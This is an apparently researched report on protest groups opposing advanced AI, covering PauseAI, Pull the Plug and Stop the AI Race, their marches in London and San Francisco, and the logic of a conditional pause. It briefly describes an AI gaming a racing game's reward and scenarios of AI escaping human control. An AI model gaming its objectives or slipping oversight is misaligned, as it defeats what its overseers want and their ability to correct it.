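# Public protest against advanced AI: participants, demands and coalitions

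## The protest groups and the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

Public protest against advanced AI began in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when handfuls of people gathered outside technology companies' offices in London, San Francisco and Brussels. A London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people, according to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report in the AI news publication Transformer. The protesters have always had differing concerns. Extinction-focused campaigners worry mainly that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Harm-focused campaigners worry about current or imminent damage from AI, such as lost jobs, unlicensed use of artists' work, surveillance and pollution. Prominent researchers in the two camps were openly at odds in 2023, so the later joint marches were somewhat surprising.

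The protesters mostly use "advanced AI" to mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and whatever the companies build next. Placards and petitions also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would exceed the best humans at nearly all of them.

People fear that such a system could end humanity partly because engineers cannot reliably tell what a modern AI model will do or why. They train the model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and training rewards whatever they managed to specify, which may differ from what they wanted. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the example of a system told to maximise its score in a racing game, which might drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. If a system that outthinks its operators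 made a similar mistake with access to money, computers or weapons, people might notice too late to correct it. Many campaigners also expect little warning. In *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023), Joseph Miller, then a 23-year-old research engineer, describes a feedback loop in which AI makes ever smarter AI. Estimates of the time left vary widely. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer profiled in *The people fighting back against an AI future* (Huck, October 2026), thinks extinction could come within two years and has put a degree on hold to campaign.

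### The open letter and the first protests

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Work on existing systems could continue.

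The signatories asked four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, but Struckman and Kupiec, writing within two months of publication, gave a figure above 50,000, so the true number is uncertain.

No general pause followed, and few of the early signatories seem to have expected one. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield,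 a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. When asked what troubled them, the contributors mentioned misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, voice-cloning fraud and job losses at least as readily as extinction.

This paper was written for a university course and used a small sample of people who chose to reply, so we cannot infer from it what proportion of all the signatories held any given view. It does show that some experts with ordinary, present-day worries were willing to sign an extinction-focused organisation's demand. James Koppel, a software researcher who did worry most about extinction, said the aim was to get as many people as possible behind some common ground.

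A protest group also took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting a job on hold because of the existential risk from AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May, according to the same page. Volpicelli (2023), in *Rag-tag group*, counted five members there, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable."

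PauseAI (2023) claimed in its press release that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI would end humanity at 10 percent or more. The group asked whether people would board an aeroplane if half of its engineers gave it the same odds of crashing. The 10 percent figure summarises researchers' opinions, and nobody can measure the risk as an airline measures crashes. PauseAI chose Microsoft for its protest because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but it addressed its demand to governments. It argued that companies in a race would not give up their position voluntarily, and that each country also had reasons not to be the first to stop. It concluded that a pause needed international agreement and wanted governments to begin with a summit.

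The Brussels protest may not have been the first. PauseAI's own list of protests includes one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. At DeepMind, Foot found two campaigners with a banner and a stall of academic papers and chocolate brownies. One was Miller, who now runs PauseAI's British branch.

On 24 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at University College London. A reporter for MIT Technology Review recalled two or three people heckling an audience of hundreds (*I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever*, 2026). Fortune China (2023) reported half a dozen young men with signs demanding that OpenAI abandon AGI, one of whom accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. In either account, the audience far outnumbered the protesters. The auditorium had 985 seats, the queue ran down the street, and admirers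 crowded around Altman for selfies afterwards. PauseAI lists the protest as "not officially PauseAI".

Six days later, on 30 May, Altman signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others also signed. Protesters had picketed Altman's and Hassabis's companies that month, and both men now agreed with them about the danger, at least in writing.

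### What divided safety from ethics

AI safety and AI ethics are both research fields that study how AI goes wrong, but in the dispute of 2023 the names referred to two camps. The safety camp was concerned with keeping very capable future systems under human control, while the ethics camp was concerned with what companies and governments were already doing with AI and to whom.

The ethics camp's best-known reply to the pause letter came within days. In the letter's first footnote, the Future of Life Institute had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the institute's use of their work in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks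 to identify synthetic media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

Critics of the letter said that hypothetical risks drew attention from actual victims. Gebru and colleagues blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology. They said the letter did not address the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, or the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell said more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

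The charge of hype is less obvious, but a chief executive who warns that a technology might end the world is also claiming that the technology is powerful. Gebru and colleagues argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do, which leads people to trust its output too much and to blame the machine for harms that its makers caused. The extinction statement, which came two months later, probably did little to ease the suspicion of hype.

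Gebru and colleagues also wanted a say for migrants under automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, artists and gig workers. They did not want the decisions left to technology executives or to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley.

Some of this criticism of the letter was unfair. Its signatories asked about propaganda and job losses, and called for liability for harm caused by AI. But they did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work the companies had taken. The one concrete measure in the headline, a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, would have left every existing product running.

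Safety campaigners gave two kinds of answer, which are in tension. One was that no other problem compares in scale to a real chance that everyone dies. Alistair Stewart, the other campaigner outside DeepMind in May 2023, called AI "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change". Matilda da Rui of PauseAI was still making the strong version of this argument in 2026. *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* reports her saying that it was a mystery why anyone who understood the problem would focus on anything else. PauseAI could reply to the charge of hype that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, were giving the same warning as the executives.

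The other answer was that people don't have to choose between addressing AI's present harms and its future risks. Stewart himself went on to talk about social media addiction, mental health and an economy unready for disruption. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter supporting three American policies against both present harms and emerging threats.

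The argument from scale could not settle much, because it persuades only people who already think the danger is real, and Gebru and colleagues had called the digital minds "imaginary". Both camps thought extinction would matter. Their main disagreement was about whether anyone was close to building something that could cause it. Researchers have since run experiments to test the separate claim that one worry takes attention from the other.

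All this made a joint protest unlikely. An ethics researcher who marched behind a banner about extinction would be spreading what she regarded as company hype. The two camps' demands also differed. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their current products, while PauseAI wanted governments to stop the next ones. Safety people were also slow to protest. They had traditionally worked from the inside, with laboratories, research centres and think tanks, and they worried about being taken seriously, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

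Gebru and colleagues agreed with the signatories of the pause letter on one point, and quoted with approval their phrase that decisions about advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This was a possible basis for cooperation, but it took time for anyone to build on it. In 2025 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, still saw no mass movement on AI. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, it pointed to scattered successes, such as the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and local bans on facial recognition, and urged organisers to connect the grievances behind them with the warnings about extinction.

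### The main groups

PauseAI wants a halt to frontier AI development until its developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. It has branches in more than a dozen countries and uses only lawful protest and lobbying. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both previously involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024 because they favoured civil disobedience, including breaking the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently, and in its proposal it cites both extinction and mass job loss as reasons. The group says both founders were no longer part of it by the end of 2025.

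Stop the AI Race is a separate San Francisco campaign from Stop AI, despite the similar name. It dates from March 2026, when protesters marched on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand a pause, according to coverage collected by Human Rights Research. Members of Stop AI joined the march.

Pull the Plug is a mainly harm-focused British group founded in late 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group is not "anti-AI" but opposes "Big Tech's undemocratic control" of it. The group wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations, and to treat the results as binding. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for its march of 5 December 2026, lists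 grievances including misinformation, copyright and data centres, but does not mention extinction. Lurken does not dismiss that risk, however, and told Transformer that present and future dangers "don't have to be played out against each other".

Climate, civil rights and labour organisers started Irreplaceable, the newest and broadest of these groups, in the United States in August 2026. It asks for "a say" over how people use AI, "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown", by which it means preventing systems that pose existential risks. Its main tactic so far has been a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among the partners. As evidence against the industry, the organisers also reproduced AI insiders' statements that the technology could kill everyone, language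 that ethics researchers had considered hype in 2023.

### Frames and coalitions

In the study of social movements, a frame is the account a movement gives of what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. PauseAI's frame in 2023 was that companies and countries were in a race that none could safely leave on its own, and that a treaty was the way out. Pull the Plug's is that a handful of companies are taking decisions that belong to the public. A coalition is a set of groups that act together for a shared purpose while each keeps its own organisation and aims. Its members may need to agree on very little, but they compete over the frame. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a marcher focused on extinction expected to regret attending a joint protest if journalists covered it as being about "Billionaire Tech CEOs Bad".

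In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They found that coalitions and framing were among the factors that shaped the outcome, along with how tangible the harm was and how easily people could attribute it to someone. Many of the cases had an identifiable victim and a particular system to withdraw, such as the algorithm that graded British school-leavers until students forced the government to drop it. Extinction has no victims yet, so the findings may carry over poorly to campaigns for a pause, but they do suggest why an extinction-focused group might want allies who can point to existing harm.

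For each protest since then, the useful questions are who came, what they demanded, what brought the different groups together and what strained their alliance.

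## The London march of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and several smaller groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. On its registration page, PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups. The afternoon march was peaceful, but the groups had different demands, and some marchers were unhappy afterwards about who they had marched with.

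### PauseAI's protest at DeepMind in 2025

Eight months earlier, PauseAI had protested in the same district without partners and over a much narrower complaint. Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, promising to test its models rigorously, consider outside evaluators' findings where appropriate, and be open about the process, including any government involvement. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a testing report. According to PauseAI (2025), Google published a thin "model card" with some internal results a month later, then added vague references to "external testers", and would not tell Fortune magazine whether any government had taken part in the testing.

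PauseAI members gathered outside DeepMind's headquarters on 30 June 2025. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state which government agencies and independent testers had examined each released model, and when. PauseAI still ultimately wanted a moratorium on frontier AI, but Google could have met these demands without halting any research.

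The campaigners staged a mock trial on the doorstep. In the Islington Tribune report *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser quoted Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, as saying it was "incredibly likely" that everyone would die if anyone built an AI we could not control. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, also said that law graduates in Germany were struggling to find jobs because firms now gave entry-level tasks to AI, and called the problem "a cross-class issue". So PauseAI was using a harm-focused argument before it had allies who shared that focus. Google DeepMind replied that it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting", a statement that did not commit it to any of PauseAI's demands.

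In August more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI about the same broken promises. A couple of months later, Google let the British government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release. PauseAI UK has pointed to this sequence, but it is hard to tell from outside how much the letter influenced Google's decision, let alone how much the protest did.

The protest was small. Foot reported beforehand in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the organisers expected more than 100 people, and PauseAI's registration page listed exactly 100. Transformer later put the turnout at a few dozen. Many of the protesters were probably already committed volunteers. PauseAI had held its first international conference in London that month, for about 60 people, and one of the protesters Loubser interviewed had flown in from Philadelphia.

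### The organisers and their demands

PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, Mad Youth Organise, Blaksox and Assemble, according to an Extinction Rebellion UK text shared in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, a mailing list post (Salleh, 2026). Mad Youth Organise wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and Blaksox works for global equity for Africa and the Global South, according to the news site Real Media. Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres around the country that weekend, also supported the march.

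PauseAI wanted the chief executive of every AI company to endorse a conditional pause, which it calls a "pause in principle". Each would publicly promise to stop if every other developer stopped at the same time, with independent auditors checking that companies and countries honoured an international treaty. The condition is meant to remove the excuse that a company stopping alone would let a less careful rival take the lead, so an executive who still refuses has to give some other reason.

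Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told the reporter Emily Chang that he would support such a pause. PauseAI therefore counted "one down, two to go", the two being Sam Altman of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic. It predicted that the next win "shouldn't take too long".

A company would give up little by making the promise, because it would not have to stop until a treaty existed, and even then it could argue that the auditing was too weak to trust. PauseAI presented the promise as the first step towards a treaty, presumably because it thought governments would find one easier to negotiate if the industry had already agreed.

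In its press release, PauseAI (2026) presented a pause as the demand of everyone who marched, but its registration page had used the heading "PauseAI's Demand". Pull The Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026), the other main sign-up page, does not mention a pause and calls for citizens' assemblies instead. After the march, the coalition issued a statement that put both demands to the government. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised it as a call for binding citizens' assemblies, stronger safeguards on advanced AI and a global pause on frontier research.

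The press release PauseAI issued on the day of the march also combines different concerns. Most of it is about extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, compares building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK complains that the government promised to make AI safety a priority but has not even held a consultation. Further down, a spokesperson for Pull the Plug grants that AI "does boring tasks for us" but objects that politicians are giving it the power to "hurt children" without asking anyone.

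### The route and the speeches

People gathered from noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. After a few short talks, they walked down a bus lane towards King's Cross station, held up traffic near Euston Road and turned up York Way to Meta. They then went on to DeepMind and Google, and finished at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury. Transformer reported that a cyclist playing Daft Punk rode at the back of the march.

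The route did not match PauseAI's demand especially well. DeepMind's head had already agreed to it, which left two executives to persuade, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive. The march passed OpenAI's office but not Anthropic's. It also passed Meta's, which was not one of the three companies PauseAI had singled out but was a relevant target for campaigners who had first objected to the technology industry over social media. Outside Meta's office, an emcee called Lydia asked the crowd whether they trusted the companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no!" each time.

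One of the guest speakers was Rachael Kent, a senior lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, worth £1.5 billion to 36 million customers. Real Media recorded Kent arguing that platforms profit from attention, and that their algorithms spread health misinformation because it attracts attention. Kent wanted the government to treat platforms as information infrastructure and to give regulators the money to audit algorithms and punish companies that cause harm. According to Transformer, the speech hardly touched on AI. In a mocking column for The Spectator, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) described a lecture by a digital economy specialist, evidently Kent, as so dull that the marchers began chatting.

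Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, talked about the electricity needed for new data centres. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, had received requests for 50 gigawatts to supply about 140 of them. Stoneham pointed out that the whole country's use had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. Developers do not build everything they request, so the comparison probably overstates future demand. Evans heard whistles and boos at the words "fossil fuels" and "nuclear power".

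The speakers also included Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, who warned about autonomous weapons and drew a parallel with nuclear arms, arguing that states "can choose coordination over competition". Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, spent twelve years in the AI industry before leaving it. He made the case for the coalition outside DeepMind, telling the crowd that they came from different organisations and did not agree on everything, but "we've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down."

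### What the marchers objected to

Marchers gave a wide range of reasons for coming. Three picture-book authors and illustrators told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". One had spent six hours making a flag with the words "AI is the thief of everything". A musician called Andy wanted the authorities to license legitimate uses of AI and forbid the rest. Andy and several others thought most of what AI did was frivolous, usually citing memes as an example. Some of them also feared that relying on AI would harm people's cognitive development. Other marchers chanted "Stop the slop!"

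Data centres and their water use came up often. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group described meeting a lawyer in his thirties who had seen the march go by and joined it. When he asked what the marchers feared most, the volunteer thought first of warfare and surveillance but found them hard to explain to a stranger, so started with data centres. The lawyer was worried about his job. He drafted documents with AI every day, and "it writes better than me sometimes," he said. The volunteer also talked to teachers, artists and programmers who feared for their livelihoods, and to people who disliked that schools and workplaces had introduced new systems without consulting them.

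One of the hosts spoke repeatedly of threats to children, women and girls. Someone handed out leaflets against designer babies, an issue unrelated to AI. According to Evans, a student told the crowd that the Pentagon was building flying robots that could kill without human involvement. That week the American defence department was publicly fighting with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Hardly anyone except Tavera mentioned the dispute to Transformer's reporter, who had expected it to come up in every conversation. Those the reporter asked had not been following the story, which suggests that the organisers had reached well beyond the usual followers of AI news.

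Some marchers also feared human extinction. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but his main concern was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. PauseAI had printed placards with lines such as "if you can't steer, don't race". Its supporters chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", and Evans heard the crowd enthusiastically take up "every one of us will die". Another popular chant, "It's not too late to regulate," applied to almost any of the marchers' complaints.

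A conditional pause would do little about most of the marchers' complaints. The companies already have the illustrators' work, and today's models can produce slop in any quantity. A halt to training would presumably reduce the need for the largest new data centres, though companies also need them to run existing models. A pause would do more for the lawyer, whose job might be safer if AI stopped improving, and most for anyone afraid of extinction. The demand fits worst with the complaint about corporate power, because PauseAI was asking chief executives for a promise, while Pull the Plug thinks chief executives should not be the ones deciding.

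The word "pause" was broad enough to accommodate some of the marchers' differences. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause, meaning a break long enough "for people to decide together what we are building". PauseAI means a monitored international halt that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe. Somebody could want the volunteer's pause without believing that AI might kill anyone, and the volunteer's account of the day does not mention extinction.

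### How many people came

Published figures for the turnout run from 100 to "thousands", partly because the people who gave them were counting different things.

| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Evans | Activists at the opening rally |
| "A couple of hundred" | Real Media | People who visited the four offices |
| "Nearly 300" | Extinction Rebellion UK text, passed on by Salleh | People gathered outside OpenAI |
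| 300 | Transformer | The crowd at its peak |
| "More than 300" | PauseAI | Marchers |
| 500 | Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | Everyone who came at any time, including to the assembly |
| "Thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK | Marchers |

The best estimate of the march's size is about 300 people. Transformer's reporter, PauseAI and a marcher who wrote about it on the discussion forum LessWrong all gave roughly that number, and the marcher thought the true figure was very likely between 200 and 500. Evans may have counted before latecomers arrived. The claim of "thousands" in one Extinction Rebellion text is surely wrong, and the other Extinction Rebellion text contradicts it.

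Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is possible but looks high. The assembly filled about a dozen tables, and the LessWrong marcher's table sat six, so perhaps 70 or 80 people took part, many of whom had also marched. The total could reach 500 only if well over a hundred people came and went during the march.

It is harder to establish how many of the marchers each group brought. PauseAI UK later wrote that its supporters and Pull the Plug's had turned out in equal numbers, but did not explain how it knew. Another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's people outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one, based on the look of the crowd and sign-ups on Luma, an event-registration site. Sign-ups are weak evidence because many people who register stay at home, as PauseAI found in 2025, and because Pull the Plug also took names through a form on a different site. The placards suggest that PauseAI had the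 larger share. The LessWrong marcher estimated that half of them were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's, but the organisers were handing placards out, so this partly reflects how many each group had printed. Many marchers may have belonged to neither group.

The split between PauseAI and its partners matters for PauseAI's account of its growth. Miller said on the day that every protest was bigger than the last, and PauseAI UK has since claimed that attendance doubles roughly every seven months. A crowd of 300 is several times the size of the one outside DeepMind in 2025. If PauseAI brought half of them, that was about 150 people. If its partners brought three people for every one of its own, PauseAI brought about 75, not many more than the few dozen of the previous summer, and most of the growth came from its partners.

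### The people's assembly

The march ended in a church hall with free hot food and what PauseAI called a "citizens' assembly-style gathering". Anyone who turned up could take part, so it was a people's assembly rather than a citizens' assembly. Real Media credits Assemble with running it.

The participants sat in small groups, each with a facilitator, and discussed what worried them about AI and what they thought should be done about it. Someone from each group then summarised its discussion for the room, and one person gave an overall summary at the end.

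According to the LessWrong marcher, three of the six people at one table worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Their spokesperson mentioned extinction first, then a long list of other concerns. The marcher thought a fair summary would have given extinction as much weight as everything else combined, but admitted that it would have been embarrassing to stand up and give one. People at another table reported that they could all agree on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI chat buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary also put extinction first in a long list of concerns.

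Extinction stayed at the top of the list, but the people who feared it most still thought it no longer got enough emphasis. This could have happened without anyone intending it. A list can show how many worries people have, but it is a poor way to show how much each one matters to them. Asking a table of people what they all accept also tends to produce small, uncontroversial requests, since a single doubter can block a large one.

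There was some confusion about the assembly's purpose. The LessWrong marcher had the impression that the results would go to some level of government. Real Media reported that the participants had worked out a strategy for building the movement, which Pull the Plug would promote over the following months. One marcher called an assembly of protesters "pretty silly", because a citizens' assembly gets its authority from being a representative sample, and people who have just marched against AI are not one. Someone else replied that it could still be useful, because people remember an argument better once they have discussed it, make friends and come back, and get used to the idea of assemblies. These are good reasons for a campaign to hold an assembly, but not for a government to treat the results as the public's view.

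### Complaints from opposite directions

The LessWrong marcher had never been to a protest before. They believed that AI companies may be close to superintelligence, that everyone will die if they build it, and that AI is otherwise good for the world. They supported the conditional pause and liked Fournes's speech. They disliked most of the rest, describing the atmosphere as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that they did not want to support.

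Some of the marcher's objections were about accuracy. One speaker attacked monopolies, although no single company has a monopoly on frontier AI. Someone said that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, when the government had begun punishing it the day before for refusing. Other objections were about values. The marcher supported nuclear power, which a speaker treated as a threat, and was insulted by a chant of "Techbros, back in the basement!" The marcher thought some of the other protesters' causes were mistaken, which is a deeper problem for a coalition than ranking the same dangers differently.

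The marcher guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller groups had chosen most of the speakers, perhaps one each, and that speakers set the tone of a march more than the crowd does. If so, PauseAI could have supplied half the crowd but only a small share of the speakers.

Several people who had been at the march replied, and most were less troubled. A full-time PauseAI volunteer accepted the description but said the march was mainly for the general public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them, rather than forum readers. The volunteer argued that turnout had grown with little dilution of the message, and that people who resent having no say over AI have taken a step towards understanding how humanity could lose control of it. This last argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about what such people will later believe, and nobody at the march could have tested it.

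Another marcher said the day had exceeded expectations and had increased their trust in Miller and in Matilda da Rui, Miller's deputy. Members of PauseAI UK's group chat debated the word "techbro" at length, and those who objected to it seem to have won. One marcher had tried to correct the balance during the march by starting a chant at the front about everyone dying if anyone builds it. The person who made the original complaint never heard the chant, but Evans apparently did, since the one in the Spectator column is nearly the same. People's impressions of the march may therefore have depended a lot on where in it they were walking.

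One commenter thought the outcome was inevitable because protest is a left-wing medium and people worried about extinction are not skilled in it. The commenter recalled that the best speaker at a 2024 PauseAI protest outside OpenAI had talked about Palestine. Someone else pointed to the March for Life, the annual American demonstration against abortion, which has drawn huge crowds for decades. Marching is therefore not inherently left-wing, although many of the people in London with experience of organising marches had learned it in climate campaigns.

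A marcher with the opposite politics had the opposite complaint. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a post written later that day, the marcher objected to "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers", who had praised AI as a transformative technology and warned of doom. The marcher thought this the worst possible basis for a popular front, because talk of doom is remote from the places where most people encounter AI, and complained that hardly anyone had explained that "AI" is a marketing term for many different technologies. The ethics researchers had made a similar criticism of the pause letter in 2023. The marcher also thought it was futile to ask companies to show their morality by welcoming regulation, and a bit silly to march past offices that were closed for the weekend.

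The LessWrong marcher thought the speeches said too little about extinction, while the critic of hype thought the same speeches said too much. Each may have noticed mainly what irritated them. Both thought the speakers represented the crowd poorly. The critic of hype found the marchers more mixed than their "figureheads" and saw potential in "various strands drawn together". The LessWrong marcher enjoyed walking among people who did not want humanity to die out, and would consider joining another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they disliked. PauseAI and Pull the Plug called their next large London marches separately, in November and December 2026.

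## The San Francisco marches on the AI companies, March to November 2026

On Saturday 21 March 2026, three weeks after the London march, about 150 to 200 people marched from Anthropic's San Francisco office to those of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stop the AI Race, a campaign organised by Michaël Trazzi, had called the march. The marchers' only demand was a conditional pause, which had been one of PauseAI's demands in London. The campaign held three more marches by mid-November, shifting its appeals from company heads to the city government and then to the presidents of the United States and China.

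### The March demand and who came

On its sign-up page, Stop the AI Race (2026) asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk to promise publicly that they would pause if every other laboratory did. It argued that the industry was already partway to such a commitment. It cited Hassabis's support for the idea, Amodei's remark at Davos in January that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race, and a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing if another laboratory was closer to AGI.

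Amodei's remark and OpenAI's charter both fell short of a conditional pause. Amodei was talking about a race with two competitors, but there were more than two. OpenAI's commitment, at least as the campaign described it, would take one company out of the race and let the leader continue.

The campaign also had a new grievance against Anthropic. The organisers said that in February the company had dropped a commitment to pause if its own AI became too dangerous. The marchers did not ask Anthropic to restore that commitment, although it was stronger than the one they wanted because it did not depend on what anyone else did.

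Trazzi marched because of the risk of human extinction. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report, Trazzi said that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself was "a danger to the human race". Most of the marchers seem to have agreed. Many had stayed away from earlier PauseAI protests, and most came because they knew someone else who was going. Futurism, a technology news site, mentioned former technology workers and researchers, along with members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT. Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder who had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic the year before, was also there.

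The speakers came from much the same circles and included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, had come from his son's birthday party. He imagined telling the boy, years later, about the adults who had protested so that he could grow up.

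Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the crowd as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", an in-joke about the wording OpenAI's board used when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Some AI-generated coverage of the march included a generated image that looked more like a typical San Francisco protest than this one did, with a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner and a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman shouting into a megaphone.

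Estimates of the turnout varied, though less than in London. Campbell reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, and Futurism nearly 200. The sign-up page lists 189 people as having gone, but such pages record registrations more reliably than attendance. Transformer gave a range of a few dozen to a couple of hundred. One participant's estimate comes to about 150, with roughly a third staying for the closing celebration in Dolores Park.

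Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. That may well be true, but the crowd was small enough that Transformer's writer thought it would have fitted comfortably into a couple of local train carriages, and the London march had been larger. The claim also leaves out protests against data centres, which many people would count as protests about AI.

### How a conditional pause is supposed to work

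The condition addresses a common objection, which Fortune (2026) also attributed to experts, that no company can credibly slow down alone. Axios (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two companies can each either race or stop. Each would most like to race while the other stops, because it would then win. Its second choice is for both to stop, its third is for both to race, and its last is to stop alone. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race, even though each would prefer that both stop.

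A company that promises to stop if its rival does is not committed to stopping alone, which would be its worst outcome. It may still be tempted to keep racing after the rival stops, depending on what its executives believe. An executive who thinks that winning the race could kill everyone, including the winner, should prefer a joint halt to winning. If executives on both sides think this, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it is confident that the other will. Public promises would then be useful, because each executive would learn that the others also wanted to stop.

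The promises would still not start a pause. If five companies all made one and none stopped, they would all have kept their word, because nobody would have met the condition. Someone would also have to name a date for all five to stop together, and the campaign was asking only for the promises.

A harder problem is how a company would know that its rivals had stopped. Trazzi's version of the demand applied only if the others "credibly" did the same, and an early version of the sign-up page from Stop the AI Race (2026) mentioned independent auditors. Without auditors, a company could announce a halt and go on training in private. Even a company that preferred a joint halt might cheat because it suspected the others of cheating. A company that is 90 percent sure that each of five rivals has stopped can be only about 59 percent sure that all five have, if it judges them independently.

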